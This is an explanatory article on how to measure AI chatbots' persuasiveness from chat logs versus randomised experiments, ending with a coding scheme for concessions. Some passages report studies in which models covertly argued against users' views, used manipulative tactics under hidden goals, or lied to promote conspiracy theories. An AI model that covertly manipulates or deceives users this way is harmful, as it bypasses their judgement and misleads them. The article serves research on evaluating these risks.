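# Measuring how persuasive AI models are from users' own chat logs

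## The proposal, and how persuasion is measured today

Companies that run AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude store very large numbers of chat logs. A chat log is the text of a user's conversation with a model, together with data such as the date and the model's version. Most people use chatbots for practical help, but some argue with them about politics or ethics. Those users' logs might show how good a model is at persuasion, which means changing someone's attitudes, beliefs or actions through words.

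The proposal to use chat logs this way came up in an online discussion of AI persuasion. Some users write, in effect, "I think X, but I'm open to changing my mind", and the model argues against X. Probably only a small share of these chats end with the user writing something like "you convinced me", but people repeatedly bring the same controversies to chatbots, so a large enough archive should contain many such endings on any one subject. A researcher could then compare models by how often users say they were convinced, or by how many messages or how much text it takes to convince them.

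Persuasion is invited when a user asks the model to argue against the user's own view. If the user later writes that the model has changed their view, that statement is a concession. The concession rate is the share of these chats that contain a concession.

The proposal was a response to the claim that AI systems get almost no practice at persuading people. According to this claim, they learn about humans from text and from training signals based on human preferences, which may teach a model to predict what people will think but not how to change it. Practice would require either a great many paid humans or a cheap substitute, such as AI systems persuading one another. Good persuasion data would therefore be very expensive, and even advanced systems might remain socially clumsy. The counterargument was that AI companies already have the data.

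The prediction that AI would be clumsy at persuasion has not held up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems shift people's views in text conversation more than championship debaters do. The argument about the cost of data is stronger, and it applies to measuring persuasion as much as to teaching it.

The technology journalist Caddy (2026) describes invited persuasion from the user's side in *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about things I strongly believe*. She asked ChatGPT to argue her out of a view she held strongly. She said it didn't persuade her, though she came away taking the opposing view more seriously. Unless Caddy had typed something that looked like a concession, a researcher who found that chat in the logs would count it as a failure, the same as a chat that had no effect on the user's view.

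### The standard experiment

Survey researchers use a finer measure, a person's attitude, meaning how strongly they are for or against something. They usually ask the person to report it as a number. The procedure varies little from study to study. The version below comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025).

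1. Recruit people. The team found adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and turned away anyone who failed a short writing test.
2. Ask for their attitude. Each person received one political issue at random and answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. Assign them at random. Some went to a conversation with a model under instructions to persuade them of a particular stance. Others went to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation.
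4. Let them talk. A conversation ran for between two and ten turns, a turn being one message from the person and one reply. People could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.
5. Ask the same three questions again, straight away.
6. Subtract the control group's average answer from the average answer of the people whom the model tried to persuade.

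A control group consists of people who go through the study without the thing under test. It is there because of how the treatment effect is defined: as the difference between what happened after a conversation and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person. If chance alone decides who gets the persuasive conversation, though, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, and the control group's answers can stand in for the missing half:

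treatment effect ≈ mean attitude afterwards (persuasion group) − mean attitude afterwards (control group)

In an invented example, a thousand people rate the statement "The voting age should be 16", and the persuasion and control groups both average 40. After the persuasion group hears an argument, it averages 52, while the control group, which hears none, averages 43. The persuasion group has risen by 12 points, but the control group has also risen by 3, perhaps because people had second thoughts when they saw the question again. The treatment effect is therefore 52 − 43, or 9 points.

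Suppose instead that people choose whether to have the conversation. Those who sign up may already be wavering. Say they start at 40, would have drifted to 48 on their own, and reach 52 after talking to the model, while those who stay away go from 40 to 41. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 11 points, when the true effect for those who took part is 4. Random assignment removes this error, but chat logs lack this kind of random assignment because users decide what to ask.

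Opinions in control groups often change very little. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, the control group's opinions before and after correlated at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the same experiment, opinions shifted even when the model had no instruction to persuade. It would be hard to tell that shift from noise without the stable control group.

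Researchers usually adjust for people's first answers in the analysis, because those answers explain much of the variation in the final ones. The adjustment makes the estimated effect more precise while leaving it about the same on average.

Earlier work used simpler designs. Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024, had 3,832 participants and involved no conversation. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it of about 250 words, and rated their support again. The claims were about subjects on which few people have fixed opinions, such as rules for AI companions. Arguments written by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, were about as persuasive as those written by humans, with no statistically significant difference. As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such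 as the freezing point of water, and their answers hardly changed.

That control catches careless answering. Anthropic raised another problem, that some participants may have reported a bigger shift because they thought the researchers wanted one. The control is weaker against this, because a participant eager to please might exaggerate a shift on AI companions but still refuse to deny that water freezes at 0°C.

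Studies also measure outcomes other than attitude change. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools seven studies, lists several, including what people intend to do, whether they comply with a request, and how effective they think a message is. According to the same review, ratings of effectiveness may overstate real persuasion. A concession in a chat is arguably closer to such a rating than to a pair of attitude scores, because the user is judging the model's arguments.

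### Two large sets of experiments

In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Averaged over the conditions tested, a conversation moved attitudes by 9.4 points relative to the control group. The average was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's stance. That second figure is probably the better comparison for invited persuasion, where the user disagrees at the start by definition, although participants in the experiments had not asked for an argument.

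A 200-word message from GPT-4o, with no chance to reply, had an effect of 6.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with the same model had an effect 2.9 points larger. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

Size explained only part of the difference in persuasiveness between models. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by more than that, with effects of 8.6 points for the August 2024 version and 11.8 points for the March 2025 version. Anyone comparing models from chat logs would have to separate such versions, even where users saw a single product name.

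Persuasiveness also depended on how the model argued. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Extra training for persuasiveness also increased the effect. The changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate, so a high persuasion score is not evidence that the user ended up with a truer belief. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its checkable claims, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

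For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

The 2026 paper compares such numbers with what skilled humans can do. First released in June and revised in November, it covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. Three of the experiments measured attitudes to ten UK policy stances, again on a 0–100 scale. This time the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so they still had the experience of talking to a chatbot, but without the persuasion. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human or AI. The models came from several companies and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

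The human side was strong, and well paid. Besides ordinary members of the public there were the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. There were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions, and there were professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues. Prizes ran up to £1,000. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured were these, in points on the scale:

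| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
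| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from a comparison within a single experiment and the others from a pooled analysis, so the two columns do not always add up to the same total.)

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and this number strongly predicted persuasion across all the conditions.

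Conversation length may be a poor way to score how quickly models succeed. The slowed-down AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one, but its conversations were almost the same length, at 6.4 turns against 6.5, so counting turns would have missed the difference. The proposal would count only the turns up to a concession, which is a slightly different measure. Counting words would also be a problem, because the more persuasive AI used far more of them.

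Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. This result is closer than the others to what people usually mean by a changed mind.

Moving a slider on a survey takes no sacrifice, so the fourth experiment measured donations, which are much harder to dismiss as politeness. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. The stakes were tiny, however, and neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers'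 was detectable when participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later.

### What logs would add, and what they leave out

Researchers must pay for every conversation in an experiment. Participants in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour. Judging by the median conversation length, their talking time alone must have cost around £50,000. Canvassers were also paid £140 an hour, and the data collection took seven months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people converse with general-purpose chatbots every week. Even if invited persuasion is very rare in those chats, a company's archive might contain more of it than any research team could afford to stage.

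Logs would also contain questions that users chose. In the experiments, the researchers or debaters picked the topics, so a participant might be discussing a policy they had never thought about and would not think about again. A user who asks to be talked out of a belief presumably cares about it somewhat. The belief may be about a job or a family quarrel, which political surveys leave out. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, make the related criticism that existing research concentrates on deliberate attempts to persuade and misses everyday requests for information and advice. Whether laboratory effects carry over to ordinary use is also disputed. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a far smaller effect when a chatbot inserted its arguments into other conversations, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where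 is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no sign of the laboratory results outside the laboratory.

Models also change quickly. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same randomised method on 19,145 people and seven models, and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. They began their first experiment in August 2025 with the most advanced models they could get. New models came out so soon afterwards that they ran a second experiment in November, and by the time the paper came out in March 2026, the other team was already testing even newer ones. A company, by contrast, can start collecting chat logs on the day it releases a model.

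However, a log has no control group. If a user gives up a belief after twenty minutes with a chatbot, the log cannot show whether the same user would have given it up after twenty minutes with a search engine, or after a night's sleep. People who invite a counter-argument may well already be losing confidence in their belief, like the waverers in the invented example. The model would then get credit for a change that began before the first message.

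A log has no attitude question either. A user who writes "I think X" might have answered 55 on the scale or 95, and one who writes "you convinced me" might have moved five points or forty. Many users shift somewhat without mentioning it, and the log doesn't record those shifts.

The last gap is the lack of a follow-up. A chat log normally stops soon after the concession, when the effect is likely to be near its largest. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on the day of the conversation to 1.9 points, still distinguishable from zero, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Because some of the AI's effect lasted for months, there is some evidence that the original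 answers were more than an attempt to please the researchers. But most of the effect was gone, which the researchers could learn only by asking again.

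## Choosing which kind of persuasion to measure

"How persuasive is this model?" can mean at least four different things, and chat logs are a good source for only some of them.

The original proposal would measure the concession rate among users who asked for an argument. Researchers can calculate this rate from logs alone, and a company could track it as part of ordinary product monitoring. If it rose from 10 to 25 per cent after an update, staff should read the conversations. The cause might be better arguments, a friendlier tone or a different mix of users, but staff can use the rate to decide when to investigate without knowing which.

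A company might also want to know how much the model changes those same users' attitudes. This is a treatment effect, so the company can't measure it from logs alone and would have to randomise or survey real users. The answer would help it decide how the model should handle such requests. Suppose a model moves people eight points towards one side of the abortion debate and only two points towards the other, while the concession rates on the two sides are the same. Most companies would want to fix that difference, but the concession rate would not reveal it.

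A government worried about elections needs a broader measure of how much a model changes the views of all its users, whether or not they asked to be persuaded. Much of this may be incidental persuasion, as when someone asks for help with an essay on rent control and ends up slightly more opposed to rent control. Researchers can use logs to see how often a subject comes up and what the model wrote about it, but not to detect the small shifts in opinion that result.

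The last quantity is how persuasive the model could be if someone instructed it to persuade. A company needs to know this if it has set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments of this kind on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind had already published some of the results in its safety documents for that model. Chat logs are a poor substitute for such experiments. If a company has trained its chatbot to present both sides, a low concession rate is weak evidence of how the same model would perform for a political campaign. The company also has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold before release, when it has no logs of the public using it.

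### Why the four can disagree

These quantities can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 invites persuasion, and these conversations shift views by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Averaged over all conversations, that adds 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005 points. Suppose the model also causes incidental shifts of 0.1 points in 2 per cent of conversations. That adds 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002 points, which is four times as much. Users are unlikely to write "you convinced me" after a shift of a tenth of a point, so counting concessions would miss most of the model's total effect.

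We can compare this model, A, with a second model, B, that often asks users whether they now agree. More of B's users say yes, although B changes their views less. B also gives unrequested opinions more often in other conversations, where its incidental shifts in users' views are 0.3 points.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Concession rate among users who asked | 20% | 30% |
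| Attitude change caused in those users | 5 points | 3 points |
| Average change over all conversations | 0.0025 points | 0.0063 points |
| Attitude change when told to persuade | 14 points | 9 points |

Model B has the higher concession rate and the larger total effect, but Model A changes more minds per request and would be more dangerous in a propagandist's hands. A ranking based on any one of these measures would mislead a reader who needed another.

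Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out in the average over all conversations. If half of the incidental shifts go towards a policy and half go equally far against it, the average is zero even though many people have changed their views. A researcher could average the size of the shifts, ignoring direction, but then random variation in people's answers would count as change too.

A chatbot's total persuasive effect depends heavily on how many people have the relevant conversation. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that, for digital content in general, popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. On this view, the number of people who ask a chatbot to argue with them may matter more to society than how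 well it argues.

### Persuasion that users did not ask for

The invented example assumes that incidental shifts are small. Kalla tested a deliberate version of them in an eight-week field experiment, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them then each had one openly persuasive conversation.

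Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If it were 25 points on a 100-point scale, these shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, they were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. But some users start such conversations themselves, so the argument depends on how many do. The covert effect (0.034) divided by the open one (0.36) is about 0.09. So if about one user in eleven had an open conversation about the policy during the eight weeks, and it worked as well on them as on Kalla's participants, the total effect would match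 that of covertly arguing with everybody. This ignores how quickly each effect fades. The real share of users is probably far lower for any single policy, and researchers could check this in chat logs.

Kalla's covert chatbot had instructions to persuade, but ordinary chatbots normally don't. The best evidence on models without such instructions comes from Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026). *DeliberationBench* tested six popular models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, with 4,088 people in the US. About three-quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic with a model, which acted as a discussion partner and had no side to argue for. The topics covered 65 proposals on matters such as tax, voting, climate and the regulation of chatbots, and these conversations lasted ten minutes on average. The remaining participants formed a control group and talked to a model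 about travel.

About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for questions on US politics, and by 1.30 points for questions about AI. These averages ignore direction and don't subtract the control group's change, so multiplying them by ten doesn't make them comparable to the 9.4 points from the *Science* experiments. Hewitt and colleagues did find a significant shift relative to the control group, which they call modest compared with the effects of models instructed to persuade.

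The study found no significant overall difference between the six models in how they affected people's views. But participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. This complicates ranking models by concession rate, because a user who finds a model compelling is presumably more likely to say so in the chat, even if the model's effect on their views is no larger.

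Hewitt and colleagues found no difference between models, but their tests could easily have missed small differences. They ran a separate test for each of the 12 topics, so each test compared six groups of only about 43 people. Chen and colleagues told their seven models to persuade and found clear differences. This contrast suggests that models may differ more in how persuasive they can be when instructed than in how much they persuade users by default. If so, ranking models from logs would be a poor guide to how they rank by capability.

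### Does laboratory persuasion carry over into ordinary life?

Even a good measurement of how persuasive a model can be doesn't show how much persuasion happens outside experiments. Researchers disagree about this, which matters for chat logs because they come from everyday use.

The most direct evidence that laboratory effects are real comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked with leading models, which tried to persuade the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions and discussed something neutral with the control group. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in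 one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers could have said they supported the petition without giving their email address.

There are other reasons to take the experiments seriously. Tadepalli, who thinks the effects don't carry over, himself cites experiments around national elections in the US, Canada and Poland in which AI conversations had several times the effect of typical political adverts. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) points out that experiments may even understate what models can do, because researchers face practical and ethical limits.

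Reaching people may not be prohibitively expensive either. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, looked separately at whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports their estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people.

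The sceptics mainly object that participants in experiments are paid for their attention. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion", and adds that people willing to take part may not hold their beliefs very strongly. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and their team accept much of this. They say that a paid survey provides a captive audience and that such engagement may be hard to get elsewhere.

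Tadepalli then looks for AI persuasion in the real world and doesn't find it. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that and lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing towards the bigger AI spender would have led polls to underestimate the Republicans. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and 1.7 per cent of them replied. Foreign influence operations have done poorly too. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

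The election results are weak evidence about conversations, because elections have many causes and an AI-generated advert differs greatly from a ten-minute argument with a chatbot. The reply rate, 1.7%, is more informative. Suppose every voter who replied had a conversation as effective as the average one in the *Science* experiments, which moved attitudes by 9.4 points. The average effect over all the voters contacted would be 9.4 × 0.017, or 0.16 points, which is too small for any election poll to detect. The laboratory result could therefore be correct even if the effect on the election was close to zero.

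Linch is more sceptical about ability itself. He defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and capturing attention, and places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. He gives more weight to his overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments. That is reasonable for his broad definition, since a persuader first has to get people to listen. But randomised experiments deserve more weight than an impression on the narrower question of what happens once a conversation has begun. The absence of visible effects also doesn't prove that there are none. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of extremist groups using AI for recruitment and of influence operations using it to produce content in many languages, but notes that such cases don't show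 how effective the influence is.

Invited persuasion in logs would be useful here because users who ask for an argument are already giving it their attention. Logs could show how often people start such arguments, on which subjects, how long they stay and whether they return to the same question. Evidence is scarcest on this part of the dispute. If invited arguments turn out to be rare, the sceptics are right about this route to mass persuasion, however large the effect of each conversation. But if millions of people have them every month, Kalla's point about force is much weaker.

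We would learn much less from logs of invited persuasion about campaigns and propagandists, who have to approach people who did not ask to be persuaded. A model could have a high concession rate among users who are already open to changing their minds and still have very little effect on anyone else.

Users who invite a counter-argument disagree with the model's side by definition, so a company that studied only them would also miss people who already agree. In the petition experiments, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not support the petition at the start, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Across models and strategies, the effect on attitudes had no detectable correlation with the effect on signing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still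 raised signing by 16.2 points. The company could therefore overlook a model that is very good at getting sympathisers to act.

### Persuasion and manipulation

All four quantities measure how much people change, but a large change may be good or bad. Someone might write "you convinced me" after sound evidence led them to give up a false belief about vaccines, or after a chatbot frightened them into giving up a true one.

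Akbulut and colleagues make the usual distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to think them over and reject them. Manipulation bypasses the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, while Simon treats manipulation as separate from persuasion, but both identify manipulation by whether the person gets reasons they can examine.

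Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of harm. Manipulation harms people as a process because it bypasses their judgement, even when it doesn't change their beliefs or actions. Its outcome may also be harmful, if it leads someone to a new belief or action that is against their interests. The experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive and wasn't instructed to use those tactics. A control group read one-sided information cards.

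In the policy experiments, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to use such tactics, and in 8.8 per cent otherwise. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs. In finance and health, the manipulative version did better on some measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, and attacks on other groups with more, but these correlations may partly reflect which participants provoked which tactics. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because a changed belief could have come from either honest or manipulative replies.

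An experiment on conspiracy theories shows the same problem with false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The model argued against the theory in some conversations and for it in others, with permission to lie. It changed average belief substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than the others did, and reported more trust in AI. User satisfaction ratings would therefore have favoured the conversations that promoted conspiracies. Debunking, however, produced more of the large changes in belief. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies.

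Logs do have one advantage here, because they include the model's replies. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to label manipulative tactics in each one, after checking its labels against human ones. A company could do the same with invited conversations and publish the frequency of these tactics alongside the concession rate. Lies would be harder to find than appeals to fear, because someone would have to check the facts.

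Hewitt and colleagues propose instead comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue in small groups, questions experts with competing views, and answers the same survey before and after. If people who talk to a chatbot tend to move in the same direction as people in these polls, that is some reason to think the chatbot's influence is healthy. The models in *DeliberationBench* passed this test on average. But a chatbot could push people in the same direction with false claims, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that the mechanisms may differ. The comparison also requires a poll on the same question, so it can't be used for personal decisions, such as whether a user should forgive her brother.

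The comparison also matters in law. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that lead people to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. He could not find where the Act or its guidelines explain what "otherwise" means. It might mean no chatbot, a different version of the same chatbot, or whatever the user would have read or heard instead. A chatbot that looks harmful compared with a careful expert might look harmless compared with the political advert it replaced, because such adverts are often misleading too.

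## Finding the conversations and coding the change of view

For any comparison, a company first has to find the conversations in which users asked for an argument, and most of its archive will be about something else. Two public collections of about a million conversations each, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, give some idea of how much searching this would take. According to *ShareChat* (2025), WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for agreeing to share their chats, while LMSYS-Chat-1M users talked to 25 models through a single website.

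Few of these people were discussing politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the political share at 3.3 to 3.9 per cent, and adds that political users often wanted information or help with a document rather than to express an opinion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found much the same among American users of WildChat, where 1,493 of 42,300 conversations (3.5 per cent) were political. That study sorted conversations with a classifier, in this case a language model given written instructions. The classifier also flagged users who asked for the model's own position. Asking for the model's position is close to inviting persuasion, but someone who asks "What do you think about rent control?" may have no view of their own to argue against.

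Neither figure covers invitations to argue, so their frequency is still a guess. If one political conversation in 350 contained an invitation, that would be about 1 chat in 10,000 overall, not counting arguments about religion, diets or family quarrels. At that rate, the whole of WildChat would contain about 100 invited conversations and perhaps 20 concessions, which is enough to try out a coding scheme but far too few to compare models. A large company has many more conversations to study. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* cites figures that put ChatGPT's traffic at 18 billion user messages a week by July 2025. If a typical conversation has ten messages, 1 in 10,000 would be 180,000 invited conversations a week.

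People in public logs may also behave unusually. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) points out that WildChat lacks users' full histories, and that people who know they are being watched may act differently. They might well be slower to reveal an unpopular view, or to admit that a chatbot had talked them out of it. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that users were testing what a model could do in relatively many LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations. A researcher looking for persuasion could easily mistake some of these for sincere arguments.

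### Searching the archive

Clio is Anthropic's tool for finding out what people use Claude for without staff having to read their chats. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. Software then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts about similar things. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of groups. It gives each group a centre, assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups into broader categories.

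Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It put 94 per cent of them in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. They estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

A company could use Clio to learn which beliefs users want to argue about and how they phrase their requests, but Clio is less suitable for counting those requests. To protect privacy, it discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, so requests to argue about unusual topics would be left out. Sorting by topic might also group a user who wants to be talked out of supporting rent control with a student writing an essay on it. To count the requests, the company would need classifiers that check each conversation in several steps.

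A cheap model can start by removing chats that clearly involve no opinion, such as debugging and translation. It shouldn't remove every chat with only one user message, even though such chats can't contain a concession. A user who asks for a counter-argument, reads it and leaves without replying should count in the concession rate as someone who did not concede. Removing such users would make the model being studied look more persuasive than it is.

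A stronger model then looks for a stated view and an invitation to argue against it. It should be given the conversation only up to the invitation. If its input includes the user's closing "you've convinced me", it will be more likely to label the opening an invitation, which would inflate the measured rate of changed views. Searching the archive for phrases like "you changed my mind" would be worse, because it would find only the successes.

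Once the model has found an invitation, it writes down the topic as a claim that somebody could accept or reject, such as "Zoos should close", and records the user's starting position. Nobody could tell later whether the user had changed sides if the topic were a vague label such as "animals".

The company also has to check whether the chatbot argued the other side, since it may have refused, given a balanced summary or agreed with the user. These conversations should stay in the count, but the company should also publish a separate rate for conversations in which the chatbot argued the other side. Otherwise a model that often refuses could look like a poor persuader. The classifier has to establish which side a reply supports. Checking for persuasive techniques wouldn't be enough, because Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one, such as an appeal to logic, in 7,654 of 7,657 replies in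 simulated everyday chats.

Finally, the classifier records the user's last position, which may not be the closest they came to the chatbot's side. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue against people's views and asked them to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. About half barely moved, ending up an average of 4 points closer to the model's side. The others ended up about 44 points closer, after moving even further early on and then partly drifting back. A user in a chat log might likewise say they are convinced after the third message and have second thoughts by the sixth.

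### A short coding scheme

Whoever does the coding, whether a person or a model, needs written rules. A short version could consist of five questions:

1. Does the user present the view as their own?
2. Does the user ask the model to argue against that view, or to change their mind?
3. What exactly is the claim, which side is the user on at the start, and how firmly?
4. Which side does the model argue: the other side, both, the user's own, or none?
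5. What does the user last say about the claim: nothing, the same view, less certainty, indecision, or the opposite view? Does the user credit the model with any change?

A conversation counts as invited if the answers to questions 1 and 2 are yes. It contains a concession if the user expresses a changed view in their last statement and credits the model. Silence needs its own code because the user may or may not have changed their mind.

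The rules are easy to apply to a user who writes "I think zoos should close, change my mind". Other cases are harder:

| What the user does | Invited persuasion? | Coding the ending |
|---|---|---|
| Practises for an essay: "My essay defends zoos. Attack it." | No, unless the user also claims the view as their own | "I'll change my conclusion" is about the essay |
| Plays a sceptical senator and asks the model to win their vote | No | The senator's change of mind doesn't count |
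| Opposes zoos and asks the model to "steelman" the other side, meaning to give its strongest case | Yes, but with a separate label | "That's a strong case" is not a concession |
| Asks for an argument, then writes "You've persuaded me to spare the zoos that save endangered species, but I'd close the rest" | Yes | Partial concession |
| Tests the model: "See if you can convince me the Earth is flat" | No, unless the user sincerely holds the view under attack and wants it challenged | "Impressive!" is praise for a performance |

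Sensible coders would probably disagree most about requests to steelman a view. These requests fit the definition of invited persuasion, but many users make them because they want to understand their opponents or prepare to argue with them. These users presumably concede less often than people who write "change my mind", so a model with many of them would get a lower rate for reasons unrelated to its arguments.

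Caddy, the journalist who asked ChatGPT to argue her out of a strong belief, did so for an article, so she was in a sense testing it. Her conversation should still count because the belief was her own, and whether a user sincerely holds a view matters more than why they started the chat.

Counting partial concessions can change the result a great deal. If 50 users in 1,000 reverse their view and another 150 soften it, the concession rate is 5 per cent when only reversals count and 20 per cent when softened views count too. A company should publish both rates.

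People also need to label a sample of the conversations, so that the company can tell whether its classifiers follow the rules and whether the rules are clear. Two people should do this separately, and the company should not be too impressed if they agree most of the time. Suppose each of them finds a concession in one conversation in ten, and they agree on 94 per cent of conversations. If they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

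kappa = (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts who labelled persuasive techniques for Poungpeth and colleagues had a kappa of 0.85 across all labels, but only 0.60 when each technique counted equally, however rare it was. Concessions are likely to be in the minority, so the lower figure is the better guide to the agreement coders might reach.

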